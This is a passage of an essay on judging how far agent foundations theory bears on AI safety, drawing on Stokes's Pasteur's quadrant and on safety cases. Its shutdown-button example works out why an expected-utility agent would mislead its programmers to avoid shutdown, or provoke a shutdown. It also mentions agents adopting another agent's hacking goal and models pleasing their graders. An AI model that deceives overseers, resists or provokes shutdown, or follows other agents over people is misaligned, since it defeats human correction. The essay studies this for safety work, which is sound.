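# Use-inspired basic research and how to judge the safety relevance of theory

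## What the mathematical theory of agency is, and why its relevance is hard to judge

Use-inspired basic research seeks general understanding of a phenomenon with a practical use in mind. The term comes from a classification by the political scientist Donald Stokes. Basic research, in the broad sense, seeks general understanding, while applied research seeks to solve a particular practical problem.

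Agent foundations is a small field within artificial intelligence (AI) that presents itself as use-inspired in this way. It is the mathematical and philosophical study of agency, or what it takes for something to have goals, form beliefs and act on them. Its researchers hope that the answers will make advanced AI safer, particularly by helping with alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its developers or users intend. However deep a result is, its safety relevance is only the degree to which it would change a decision in a way that lowers the risk from AI systems. The decision could be a developer's choice of training method or a government's choice to hold back a release.

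### What the field studies

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who works in the field, compares the aim of a mathematical theory of agency to what Newton achieved in the *Principia*. The *Principia* let people answer questions about moving bodies, and a theory of agency would let them answer questions about how agents may act and how to build safe ones. Nobody has such a theory yet. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still treats the definition of an agent as an open problem and develops two rival views of it. One, from economics and game theory, treats an agent as a utility maximiser. Such an agent assigns each outcome a number called its utility, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The other view treats an agent as an active predictor.

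Much of agent foundations starts from cases where the utility-maximiser model fails. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) collected several of these cases in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

Decision theory studies which action is best, and it has difficulty when other things in the world resemble the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so recommends defection. But the copy runs the same code and will make the same move, so both would do better if the program cooperated. To choose correctly, the program has to work out what would happen if it took an action that, because it is deterministic, it may never take. Soares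 and Fallenstein pointed out that no satisfactory theory of such "logical counterfactuals" existed, and that the problem gets harder if the opponent matches the program only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. For example, someone with the complete plans of a complicated machine of ramps and levers may still not know which chute the ball will drop from, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner who immediately sees every logical consequence of each hypothesis, which no physical computer can do.

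Another problem is how to model the agent's place in the world. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known formal model of a very capable agent, learns about an unknown environment and acts to maximise its reward, but it sits outside that environment and exchanges signals with it through a fixed channel. A real machine is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside that world, and its own parts can break or be altered. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) surveyed the obstacles to a theory of such agents in *Embedded Agency*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) continues this work by adapting AIXI so that the agent predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment's.

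Corrigibility is the topic with the clearest link to safety. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off.

### A worked example: the shutdown button

A short calculation shows why corrigibility is harder to arrange than it sounds. In this example, an agent gets 10 units of utility for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down. Its programmers have a shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that they will press it if the agent works normally. Working normally therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

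Suppose the agent can also first mislead the programmers about how things are going. This lowers the value of the finished task from 10 to 9, but it cuts the chance of a button press to one in ten. The expected utility is now 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1. An agent that maximises expected utility will mislead its programmers because shutdown scores lower than finishing the task, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

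Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved the general result in *Corrigibility* (2015). If an agent can make a button press less likely by giving up some payoff, doing so is worthwhile whenever the shutdown payoff is below a certain threshold. With the numbers above, the threshold is 7.75.

Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious repair, raising the agent's payoff for shutting down, fails because it gives the agent an incentive to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the shutdown payoff is now 20. Working normally is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. Suppose also that the agent can raise the chance of a button press to nine in ten, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, if it gives up one unit of its payoff from working. Doing so is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent will try to get itself shut down.

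A payoff of exactly 10, equal to the value of the finished task, removes both temptations. A technique called utility indifference uses this idea, but it has its own problems, which *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains with everyday gambles. An agent that expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button has no reason to prepare for a press. If it is directing a fleet of drones, it won't give up any of its score to make sure they can land safely before it shuts down. New information can also end the agent's indifference. If the task is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, the programmers might set the shutdown payoff at the average, 10. An agent that then learns the task is worth nothing gains by having the button pressed.

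Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, builds only successors that also obey it, and otherwise does its job. They had no design that met all these conditions. The problem remains open more than a decade later. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes corrigibility as hard to guarantee in theory, and it lists designing agents that defer to legitimate authority while still refusing misuse as an unsolved problem.

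### Who has done the work

For about a decade the centre of the field was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's own account, agent foundations became its focus in 2013. In the 2014 agenda, MIRI called the core of the work "highly reliable agent designs", and the funder Open Philanthropy later had it reviewed under that name. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment research, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and communications now came first.

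In June 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. It explained that, as AI advanced, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". In the same statement, MIRI called the team's output "stellar". By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) was warning that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research.

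MIRI's complaint was about time. It did not fault the theorems or call the questions irrelevant, so its withdrawal is only limited evidence against the programme. Still, a funder should consider that the people with the most reason to believe in the programme stopped funding it.

The research itself went on elsewhere, in small groups. Iliad planned the third Agent Foundations conference, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, for about 35 people, according to its *Announcing* notice. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual survey of AI safety, and its *Theory* page lists nine lines of theoretical work with 65 papers in total. Ten of the papers come under agent foundations proper and nine under corrigibility; others concern how minds form concepts, or what a safety procedure could guarantee given unlimited resources. The counts are rough. The reviewers spent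 about two hours on each entry, and a reader whose own work appeared in the survey found invented titles listed for that work.

One of the newer groups is AIXI Labs, which studies risks and safeguards in variants of Hutter's model and plans to apply the best ideas to agents built on language models. Its job advertisement on AcademicJobsOnline lists a core team of three: Hutter, Aram Ebtekar and the founder, Cole Wyeth. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. According to a footnote in the launch announcement, Wyeth now thinks superintelligent AI may arrive quite soon and is moving from curiosity-driven theory to direct safety research, partly because his earlier view of what language models could not do had led him to poor predictions.

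### Why relevance is hard to judge

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda concerned machines smarter than any human, which nobody knew how to build when they wrote it. They accepted that starting early risked producing irrelevant work, but thought the risk of making no preparations was substantially larger. Eleven years later, Altair (2025) described the field similarly in *Agent foundations*, writing that researchers are trying to understand a phenomenon that has not happened yet. He sees no use in experiments on existing models because he thinks they do not display this phenomenon, a claim that critics dispute.

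That view is harder to hold now than it was in 2014. *Math for AI safety* cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal, hacking the website Hugging Face, that came from another AI agent rather than a human. These are agents in a fairly ordinary sense of the word, so a theory of agency should be of some use in understanding them. But they are not yet the systems that worried Soares and Fallenstein, and it is uncertain how far findings about one kind of system apply to the other.

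A proof takes its assumptions as given, so even a correct proof does not remove uncertainty about its relevance. The calculations about the shutdown button are correct, but they describe an AI system only if the system behaves like a maximiser of expected utility and has some grasp of what makes people press the button. A language model learns its behaviour from text and from rewards during training, without anyone writing a utility function into it.

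A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement found it plausible that a theorist could define a series of learning agents that come ever closer to AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems companies actually train come closer to AIXI as they improve. The distinction is useful because mathematics can settle the first claim, while the second depends on facts about training that mathematics can't establish. AIXI Labs itself grants that its belief in convergence needs a more rigorous case.

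In most fields, people discover that a theory is bad by using it, and then they try again. Altair worries that with AI "we may not get more than one chance". Soares and Fallenstein give a small example of how a system can pass every test and still surprise its makers. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. This design would never have evolved in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing is not enough, and that people also need to understand why a system should behave well. This is a fair argument for doing theory. But having only one chance would also remove the usual way of telling good theory from bad, because a wrong assumption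 may come to light only in the system that people most needed to get right.

Progress along the way doesn't give much of a signal either. One reader of Altair's agenda had an intuitive worry about how anyone would know that real progress was happening. Altair expected even incremental results to take years and hoped for a substantial body of them after six, so a funder who finds nothing usable after two years has learned very little.

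### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about agent foundations often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. They may be asking whether the mathematics is correct, whether it is good theory, or whether it makes AI safer, and a yes to one of these does not answer the others.

The shutdown result is correct, and its proof takes only half a page of algebra. Its merit as theory is more mixed. It explains a good deal while assuming only that an agent maximises expected utility. But it formally describes manipulation as an action that gives up some utility and makes a button press less likely, which does not quite capture manipulation, as Soares and colleagues acknowledged. An agent that takes extra trouble to make its helpers obedient, and so reassures its programmers, fits the description without manipulating anyone.

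A good theory of agency may not make AI systems safer. Wyeth, who works in the field, argues in *We are confused about agency* (2026) that even an agent built on sound theoretical principles tends to become opaque as it runs, so people could understand agency in general and still not understand what their own machine has learned. He would rather researchers identify the specific confusions that bear on safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably accept correction from another. In the discussion that followed, a critic replied that the flaws in utility theory point to a better general theory. Wyeth doubts that one exists for agents with limited computing power. Settling that disagreement would not establish that the theory makes anything safer. The theory might even make things less safe, because progress on it could, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged of their own topics,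 make it easier to build intelligent systems of every kind, including unsafe ones.

Mathematical depth is also a poor guide to relevance. The shutdown theorem is close to trivial, but it has a practical use. A developer who had planned to reward a system for accepting shutdown would have reason, after reading the proof, to check whether the system had started looking for ways to be shut down.

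## Classifying a research programme by its aims: the linear model and Pasteur's quadrant

The shutdown theorem came with a use, but most proposals that reach a funder have no result yet, only a question and the researcher's reasons for thinking it worth asking. People who study science policy have argued since the 1940s about how much weight to give those reasons, and whether basic research should aim at a use at all.

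### What Bush argued

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the country could use the office's methods in peacetime. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) answered that the government should pay for basic research, mostly in universities, and let scientists choose their own subjects.

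Bush divided research into basic and applied. Basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends" and produces general knowledge. This knowledge helps with many practical problems without completely solving any of them, and applied research then supplies the complete answers. Bush called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and compared its results to capital that industry draws on.

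He thought it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research would lead to highly useful discoveries, but he thought nobody could predict the results of any one investigation. Suppose, for illustration, that one project in fifty leads to something useful, and that projects succeed or fail independently. A government that funds 500 projects can expect about ten successes and has less than a one in 20,000 chance of getting none, while a charity that funds a single project has a 98% chance of getting nothing.

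Bush was advising the government, but someone who funds agent foundations is in a position closer to the charity's, because the field is small and its projects are not independent. Many of them depend on the assumption that advanced AI systems will behave roughly like utility maximisers, and if that assumption is wrong, they will tend to fail together.

Bush's report also had a political purpose, which Donald Stokes described in a 1994 lecture printed in Columbia University's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995* (1994). Scientists wanted to keep government funding after the war without government control. Bush proposed a single research foundation that would choose its own director, but the plan failed, and other agencies took over nuclear, military and medical research. Stokes thought Bush's account of basic research survived partly because scientists then needed another argument for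 their independence.

Stokes argues that Bush defined basic research by its search for general laws, and that later readers turned the phrase about practical ends into a definition. Bush's text supports this reading. He wrote that much of the scientific research in government agencies lay between basic and applied, since it had practical objectives but often involved long investigations "of a fundamental nature". Bush had therefore already noticed the kind of work that Stokes later named after Pasteur, but did little with the observation.

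### Did anyone believe the linear model?

The linear model adds an order of events to what Bush said. *The Linear model of innovation* (Godin, 2006) describes the model as a sequence that starts with basic research, goes on to applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950, stated a strong version of the model in its second annual report, writing that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding" (quoted in Works in Progress' *innovation is not linear*).

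Historians disagree about where the model came from and whether anyone held it. Godin found that the people who used or attacked it rarely cited an original source. In a later seminar, he credited it to W. Rupert Maclaurin, an MIT economist who analysed innovation as a series of stages in the 1940s and 1950s. The historian David Edgerton argues in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy* that academics invented the linear model in the 1980s as an account of what earlier policymakers had supposedly believed. He says that it is not in Bush's report and that no serious analyst ever held it, because everyone involved knew that most of the money went into developing existing techniques for the military and industry.

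Christopher Freeman, an economist of innovation, took a middle position. In a passage reproduced on the page *Linear model of innovation*, he granted that the idea was once quite influential, but thought that few people had upheld it as strongly as its critics suggest. This seems about right. The National Science Foundation's report shows that at least one important funder put the sequence in writing. Bush also came closer to the model than Edgerton allows, since he wrote that new products rest on principles developed "in the purest realms of science". Edgerton is more convincing about how governments spent their money.

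For a funder, the most useful contribution to this debate is *In Defense of the Linear Model* (Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo, 2010). Balconi and colleagues distinguish the model from the caricature that critics usually attack, and argue that a refined version can accommodate many of the criticisms. They also argue that the model does not by itself favour any policy, so drawing a recommendation from it requires further assumptions.

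Even if every important technology rests on earlier basic research, most basic research may lead to no technology, just as every lottery winner bought a ticket but most tickets lose. An advocate who defends a theory of agency by pointing to the theories behind radio or computing therefore also has to argue that this theory resembles those theories in whatever made them useful.

### The case against steering

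Some scientists have argued that aiming research at a use makes it less useful. Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the case in his 1939 essay "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge". He credited James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz with radio. Maxwell worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves and Hertz detected them, and Flexner said neither man was concerned with their use. He thought Marconi had contributed only the last technical detail.

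Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, explained why steering research might fail in his 1962 essay "The Republic of Science". He asked readers to imagine a group assembling a large jigsaw puzzle. They do best working in sight of one another, so that each can respond when someone else's piece opens up a new place to build. A supervisor directing everyone would slow them down, because the knowledge of which step is possible next is spread among the people at the table. Polanyi was also a campaigner, and Edgerton lists him among the leading figures of a lobby for freedom in science, which opposed the central planning then popular on the left.

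Polanyi told a story about how hard it is to foresee a theory's uses. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC programme when someone asked what practical use the theory of relativity might have, and neither of them could think of one.

The New Atlantis similarly argues that the Manhattan Project, the most directed research effort in history up to then, depended on discoveries about atoms that scientists had made over many years without practical goals. In Edgerton's account of the British bomb project, however, few of Britain's leading atomic physicists were involved at the start, a manager from the chemical company ICI ran the project, and industry did much of the work. In his summary, universities "produced people and knowledge, not inventions".

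The case against steering has some force. If Russell and Polanyi could not see a use for relativity forty years after Einstein published it, a reviewer is unlikely to predict a theory's uses from a two-page proposal. But the argument gives less support to agent foundations than its supporters might hope. If nobody can foresee the uses of theory, nobody can foresee that a theory of agency will be useful for safety, and a funder has no more reason to pay for it than for any other strong mathematics.

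The unforeseen use in Polanyi's example was a weapon. Bush and Flexner wanted research to be useful in general, and almost any unforeseen use would serve that aim. Someone who wants to lower the risk from AI needs a particular kind of use, and an unplanned application could just as easily raise the risk. The delay also matters, since MIRI's leaders gave up on their own programme because they doubted its results would arrive in time.

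### Stokes's two questions

Stokes thought the whole argument rested on a mistaken picture of research as a line from basic to applied, in which any step towards use was a step away from understanding. In his lecture he asked where Louis Pasteur belonged on this line. Pasteur would have to go at both ends, because he wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the deepest level and also worked on silkworms, anthrax in sheep, spoilage in wine and rabies in people. Placing him in the middle would be wrong, because he was fully committed to both aims.

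Stokes replaced the single line from basic to applied research with two separate scales. One is whether a quest for fundamental understanding inspires the research, and the other is whether considerations of use inspire it. Answering yes or no on each gives four cells. *Pasteur's Quadrant* (Stokes, 1997) developed this scheme into a book-length case for a new agreement between scientists and government.

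| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr sought a model of the atom with no immediate use in mind, though his ideas later "remade the world", as Stokes put it. Edison's laboratory was rushing to sell electric lighting. When Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, he noticed and recorded what is now called the Edison effect, but he did not stop to think about it. If he had, he might have shared the credit for discovering the electron.

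The unnamed cell also contains research. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes Stokes's example of the careful records of markings and sightings behind Peterson's guide to North American birds. The people who compiled them were curious about particular birds and sought neither a general theory nor a product.

Stokes also replaced the linear model's sequence with two loosely connected trajectories, scientific understanding and technological skill, that each rise over time. Understanding often grows through pure science, and technology often grows through tinkering, without either helping the other. At times either one strongly affects the other, often through use-inspired basic research.

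His best example is Irving Langmuir, who worked at General Electric in the early twentieth century. In this case the technology came before the science. Langmuir became interested in the surfaces of the company's electronic components, which were unlike anything scientists had seen before. Working out their physics won him a Nobel Prize and gave General Electric patents that protected its market for years.

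Stokes did not rank the cells of his diagram, although many readers took him to mean that all good research belongs in Pasteur's quadrant. Klahr, a psychologist, rejects that reading. He points out that Stokes drew no arrows on the diagram, though other writers often add some leading towards Pasteur, and that a later diagram in the book lets work pass from any of the three named cells to others. But Klahr slightly overstates Stokes's neutrality. In the lecture, Stokes said that a more realistic view of science would "very much accent the importance" of Pasteur's quadrant. Stokes also expected this emphasis to help pure science, since a country that pays to solve a problem tends to end up paying for the pure research around it.

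### Problems with sorting by motive

Stokes's questions are about what inspires the research, so the answers describe the researcher as much as the work. Suppose two mathematicians independently prove the same theorem about agents, one to make AI safer and the other out of interest in the problem. Their work goes into different cells, but the theorem's usefulness is the same in both cases.

Motives are also hard to establish. Flexner presented Maxwell as having no thought of use, but the AI safety researchers whose proposal appears below list the same work as use-inspired, on the grounds that engineers needed better transmission cables. If people can disagree about a physicist as closely studied as Maxwell, a funder should not put much trust in a grant application's impact statement. Applicants also have a reason to describe a use whether or not it affected their choice of problem.

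Stokes offered a stricter test, although he gave it little emphasis. He described Pasteur's quadrant as the place for work that both aims directly influence "in its course". A funder can ask whether the researcher would choose different problems or make different simplifying assumptions if the intended use no longer existed. If not, the use isn't influencing the research.

A project can also change cells as it proceeds. Pasteur's work on fermentation began as a job for French makers of wine, beer and vinegar, and it led him to discover that some microbes live without oxygen. His work on vaccines moved in the opposite direction, from research to application, when a botched experiment in his study of livestock diseases gave him the clue to a treatment. The Bell Labs team that invented the transistor had to stop building several times to work out new physics. These researchers may have switched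 quickly between aims rather than always holding both. A defender of Stokes can fairly reply that one should classify each step separately, and that the label matters most at the start, when researchers are asking for money and there is nothing else to judge by. But a funder would then have to classify the work again as it proceeds.

The most serious gap is that the scheme contains no information about the odds of success. Bohr, Edison and Pasteur are all famous because their work succeeded. Many other people must have sought both deep understanding and a practical benefit and achieved neither, and they would belong in the same cell as Pasteur. Placing a programme in that cell describes only what its researchers hope to achieve. Estimating how often such programmes succeed requires counts of research projects, including the failures, and neither diagram contains them.

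### Discovery and invention

Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel (2013), in *The Discovery-Invention Cycle*, think that Stokes should have given up the words "basic" and "applied". Their main objection is that he looked at what researchers wanted when they did the work, rather than at how other people took it up over the following decades. They prefer to talk about discovery, which creates new knowledge and facts about the world, and invention, which accumulates and creates knowledge that results in a new tool, device or process for a specific purpose. Research moves back and forth between the two.

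They illustrate this with six Nobel Prizes in physics related to information technology. The 1956 prize went to William Shockley, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain for discovering the transistor effect, but they had to invent a working transistor to demonstrate it. Later transistors contained a thin conducting layer in which electrons move in only two dimensions. Klaus von Klitzing won the 1985 prize for discovering, in experiments on such layers, that a certain voltage rises in exact steps.

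Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer invented layered semiconductor structures that made it possible to run lasers at room temperature. Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui built on that invention to make much better two-dimensional layers, in which they found what looked like particles with a third of an electron's charge. Nobody had set out to find these. The invention made the discovery possible, whereas the linear model puts discovery before invention.

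The example is persuasive about how ideas travel, but it is weaker evidence about what to fund because a sample of Nobel Prizes, like Stokes's three success stories, leaves out everything that failed. Narayanamurti and colleagues also conclude that how much time researchers have explains radical innovation much better than their motives do. Their evidence for this is limited to the six prizes and the lead author's experience with semiconductors.

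Classifying research by its results is more meaningful than classifying it by motives, but a funder has to decide before there are any results. The cycle is therefore most helpful for a programme that has been running for a while, when a funder can ask whether anyone outside the programme has built something with its discoveries, and whether anything built elsewhere has given its theorists a new phenomenon to explain. Narayanamurti and colleagues suggest looking for bottlenecks in this exchange. In agent foundations, theory was for many years far ahead of anything it could be tested on. Now that companies run large numbers of AI agents, there may be too few theorists studying them.

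### A future safety case as the use

In AI safety, "use" needs a more specific definition. Pasteur could study sick sheep, but a theorist who wants to make a future AI system safe has no such system to study, and "making AI safe" is too vague a goal to guide the choice of a problem.

In late 2024 a group of AI safety researchers suggested a more definite aim, a future safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The group took the idea from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires engineers to show that a new reactor design has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage. The Commission's guidance specifies which methods, assumptions and approximations they may use. This works because physicists understand what goes on inside a reactor. The researchers did not think anyone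 could yet make a similar case for an AI system advanced enough to be very dangerous, because the underlying science was missing. They wanted basic researchers to use the gaps in the argument to decide what to work on.

For example, suppose a developer argues that a model will accept being shut down because it did so in every test. The weak step is the inference from the tests to the real world, where the stakes are different and the model may be able to tell that nobody is testing it. Running more tests of the same kind does not fix this weakness. The developer needs general knowledge about when a tendency learned in training will persist in new conditions. A theorist who chose that question because of this gap in the argument would be doing use-inspired basic research, even if they worked on it for years without reading a single safety case.

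To explain how such different people could work together, the group borrowed two ideas from the study of science. The historian Peter Galison used the term "trading zone" for an arrangement in which groups with different training and standards cooperate without having to agree about everything. A "boundary object" is what they cooperate on. It has to be definite enough for everyone to work on and loose enough for each group to interpret in its own way.

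The group's example is the development of radio transmitters during the Second World War. Physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electrodynamics, radio engineers saw it as a design problem about inputs and outputs, and governments needed it to win the war. The engineers got new tools for designing microwave circuits. The physicists picked up the engineers' habit of thinking in inputs and outputs, which later influenced their work on quantum electrodynamics. A safety case could play the same role for AI. People who test models would treat it as something to build, policymakers as a standard to write into law, and basic researchers as a source of questions.

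The proposal is sensible, but the analogy makes it look more promising than it is. Galison was describing collaborations that had already happened, and the group admits that using his idea to guide new ones is unorthodox. The wartime physicists and engineers also had little choice about cooperating, and they could test a transmitter by switching it on. Nobody can get that kind of feedback on a safety case for a system that does not exist.

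The group also left the content of these safety cases for later work. Until someone specifies that content, researchers can claim that almost any work on AI contributes to a safety case. This becomes a demanding standard only when researchers say which step of which argument their result would support.

The same researchers also sort basic research by whether it is legible, meaning that applied scientists can easily see why it matters to them, and whether it is oriented, meaning that it addresses safety concerns. They consider much of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, to be both. They see agent foundations as oriented but not legible, because it has little connection with present-day systems and uses language that most engineers can't understand. Much of physics and neuroscience is neither. Research on making training cheaper, which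 they do not discuss, is legible to engineers but not oriented toward safety.

This distinction is helpful because illegible work needs translators, while work without orientation needs someone to introduce its experts to the problems of AI safety. The group worries that experts with a poor orientation could make AI more capable without making it safer.

Calling agent foundations illegible, however, suggests that the work is relevant and that engineers can't see how. An engineer who reads a paper on logical counterfactuals and sees no connection with language models may be missing one, or there may be none. An outsider can't tell which. One way to find out is to pay someone to translate the work into terms engineers use and see whether anything useful remains, which would cost much less than funding the programme for another ten years.

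### Four agendas

Real research agendas are harder to sort than Bohr and Edison, and the disagreements are more informative than the labels.

Suppose a decision theorist finds a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, which is needed to analyse the case of the program that plays against its own copy. The work is plainly a search for general understanding. Soares and Fallenstein chose the problem with safety in mind, so one judge would put it in Pasteur's quadrant. Another could object that philosophers would be interested in the problem even if there were no AI, and that the theorem would look the same. By Stokes's stricter test, the second judge has a case unless the researcher can show where the concern for safety changed the work, perhaps by ruling out an elegant solution that no physical computer could run.

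Singular learning theory shows why it matters which use counts when classifying research. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain how statistical models learn when many different settings of their internal parameters produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. The theory also gave statisticians a practical way to compare models, so Watanabe's work arguably belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, though that use has nothing to do with safety. Some AI safety researchers have since taken up the theory to understand what networks learn during training. Both bodies of work have a use, but only the later one has a safety use, and someone judging its safety relevance may also want to know what developers would do differently if it succeeded.

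Computational mechanics changed classification without any change in its mathematics. It is a theory from physics that measures the structure in a process by finding the smallest model that predicts the process as well as possible. For most of its history it belonged in Bohr's quadrant, and an AI safety funder would have called it neither legible nor oriented. It became relevant to interpretability when researchers from outside the field applied its existing theorems to the inner workings of neural networks.

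A funder who insisted on a safety use would have rejected the original work, and an opponent of steering would say that this supports Flexner. But the funder would have lost very little, because physicists developed the theory without any money for AI safety. AI safety lacked someone who knew both fields. A small budget for people who look for such theories may do more good than a large one for producing new theories in the hope that they fit.

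Training from human feedback seems easy to classify. People compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train the model towards the answers people prefer. The safety case proposal classes this as applied research, which puts it in Edison's quadrant. One possible objection concerns the use. The method also makes products more pleasant to use, so a sceptic might say that companies would have paid for it anyway. Another objection is that the method has contributed to basic research, as General Electric's components did for Langmuir. Models trained this way sometimes learn to please their graders instead of doing what the graders want, which has given theorists a new phenomenon to explain.

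### What a funder can learn from the label

Asking Stokes's questions takes little effort, and it can reveal that a programme is not aimed at any use. This is not a fault, but the funder should then judge the work as pure basic research, by its scientific quality, and admit that the money is not improving safety in any foreseeable way. That may suit a foundation that wants to support mathematics, but a foundation that has promised its donors to lower the risk from AI should not accept it, at least not for most of its budget.

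The questions can also reveal when a proposal mentions a use only in its introduction. A researcher who says "this will help us understand agents, and understanding agents will help with alignment" is expressing a hope. If the researcher instead says "developers could use this to tell whether a model that accepts shutdown in tests will accept it in deployment", they have identified a decision, and other people can argue about whether the theory would help with it.

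Beyond that point the label is not much help, because it is easy to name a use, and a hopeless programme can have as good an intended use as a promising one. The purpose of a shutdown button is obvious, for example, but corrigibility is still an unsolved problem.

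## Tracing the path from a theorem to a safer system

A funder who knows what a theorem is meant for still needs to see the steps from the theorem to that use. Researchers can write this "path to use" as a chain of falsifiable claims, each of which other people can check separately.

### Six links

A path from a theorem to a safer AI system has six links, and it fails if any one of them fails.

| Link | What would support it | What would break it |
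|---|---|---|
| The definitions capture the right thing | Clear cases fall on the side of the definition where people expect them | A system meets the definition and is still plainly dangerous |
| The theorem is true | Other mathematicians or a proof-checking program verify the proof | Someone finds a counterexample or a gap |
| Its assumptions roughly hold for real systems | Measurements on real systems agree with the assumptions | Real systems violate an assumption that the proof needs |
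| The result changes what someone does | A developer or regulator names a decision that would come out differently | Everyone would act the same way without the result, or acting on it costs too much |
| The change lowers risk | Systems built the new way fail less often in serious tests | The danger moves elsewhere, or unsafe systems become easier to build |
| All this happens in time | The remaining steps fit into the years available | Dangerous systems arrive first |

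Mathematics can settle only the second link. The others depend on judgement and on facts about machines and people.

No real system meets a theorem's assumptions exactly, so the third link is whether the conclusion still holds when a system departs slightly from them. A theorem that also bounds the error from such departures is more useful than one that holds only when the assumptions are met exactly.

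The fourth link is the easiest to check early. A funder can ask a developer what they would do differently if the theorem were already proved. If the developer can't think of anything, the theorem may still be useful, but the researcher should know this before spending three years on the proof.

### Four kinds of help

The links between a theorem and a safer system depend on what kind of help the theory offers. Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, describes four kinds in *How theory can help AI safety*.

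Direct calculation is the most demanding way to apply a theory. Newton used his theory to work out the paths of projectiles and the timing of tides. To do the same for AI, someone would have to describe a real system in the theory's terms and calculate numbers that engineers could use.

A theory can also prove that something is possible. Einstein's equation E = mc² showed that a little matter could in principle release an enormous amount of energy, which gave physicists a reason to study radioactivity further. Dovetail thinks a mathematical description of a corrigible AI system would similarly give engineers a reason to build one.

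Other results show that something is impractical. Chaos theory, combined with weather observations, lets forecasters calculate how fast their errors grow, which gives them a strong reason not to attempt a forecast for a particular day next month. Dovetail would like a comparable result about an AI system that roughly maximises a slightly wrong utility function. No theorem settles how badly that would turn out, and many researchers' views about AI risk depend on the answer.

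The last kind is a qualitative description of behaviour. Software engineers avoid procedures whose running time grows with the cube of the input size, even if they haven't calculated the time in seconds. Policymakers knew how viruses spread through networks, so they could limit people's contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic without getting the limit exactly right.

Dovetail expects its work to yield mostly qualitative results rather than direct calculations. For example, it hopes to find a training method that produces corrigible agents with a probability above zero. That result alone would be of little use to a developer, because the probability could be as low as one in a billion. Dovetail adds that further work could establish a minimum probability and turn it into recommendations for writing training code. A funder should count that further work as part of the path to a safer system.

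Dovetail considers it crucial that researchers have at least some explanation of how their work could lead to an application, but says they are mostly guided by rougher ideas, such as that understanding helps people take better actions. That is reasonable for a mathematician choosing what to try next, since few lemmas have a visible connection to a product, but a funder needs more because the same idea would justify almost any research, including research that makes AI more dangerous. The full path from theory to application is most useful when a grant begins and when it comes up for renewal.

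### Four cases for the same research

Supporters of a programme may also have different paths in mind. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects four arguments for MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD).

The most modest claim is that the research has some incidental value for safety, whether or not it deserves priority. The main dispute is whether it does more harm than good by making AI more capable. Wei Dai, who did early work on decision theory, gave this concern as a reason for stopping. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't help a funder choose between this research and something else.

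MIRI's own staff have mostly justified their research as "deconfusion". They argue that people are confused about basic matters such as counterfactual reasoning, and that clearing up this confusion will help them notice and fix safety problems, even if it doesn't produce an exact theory. MIRI compared working without such understanding to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. The main disagreement is over whether an inexact theory can help when several steps separate it from a working system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks it can't. Others think machine learning research would clear up the confusion better.

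The third case is "precise specification", a theory of rational agency exact enough for people to build an advanced AI system from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Someone could deny that such a theory exists, perhaps because good reasoning is inherently messy. They could also accept that it exists but suspect that it would take too many resources to use in a practical system.

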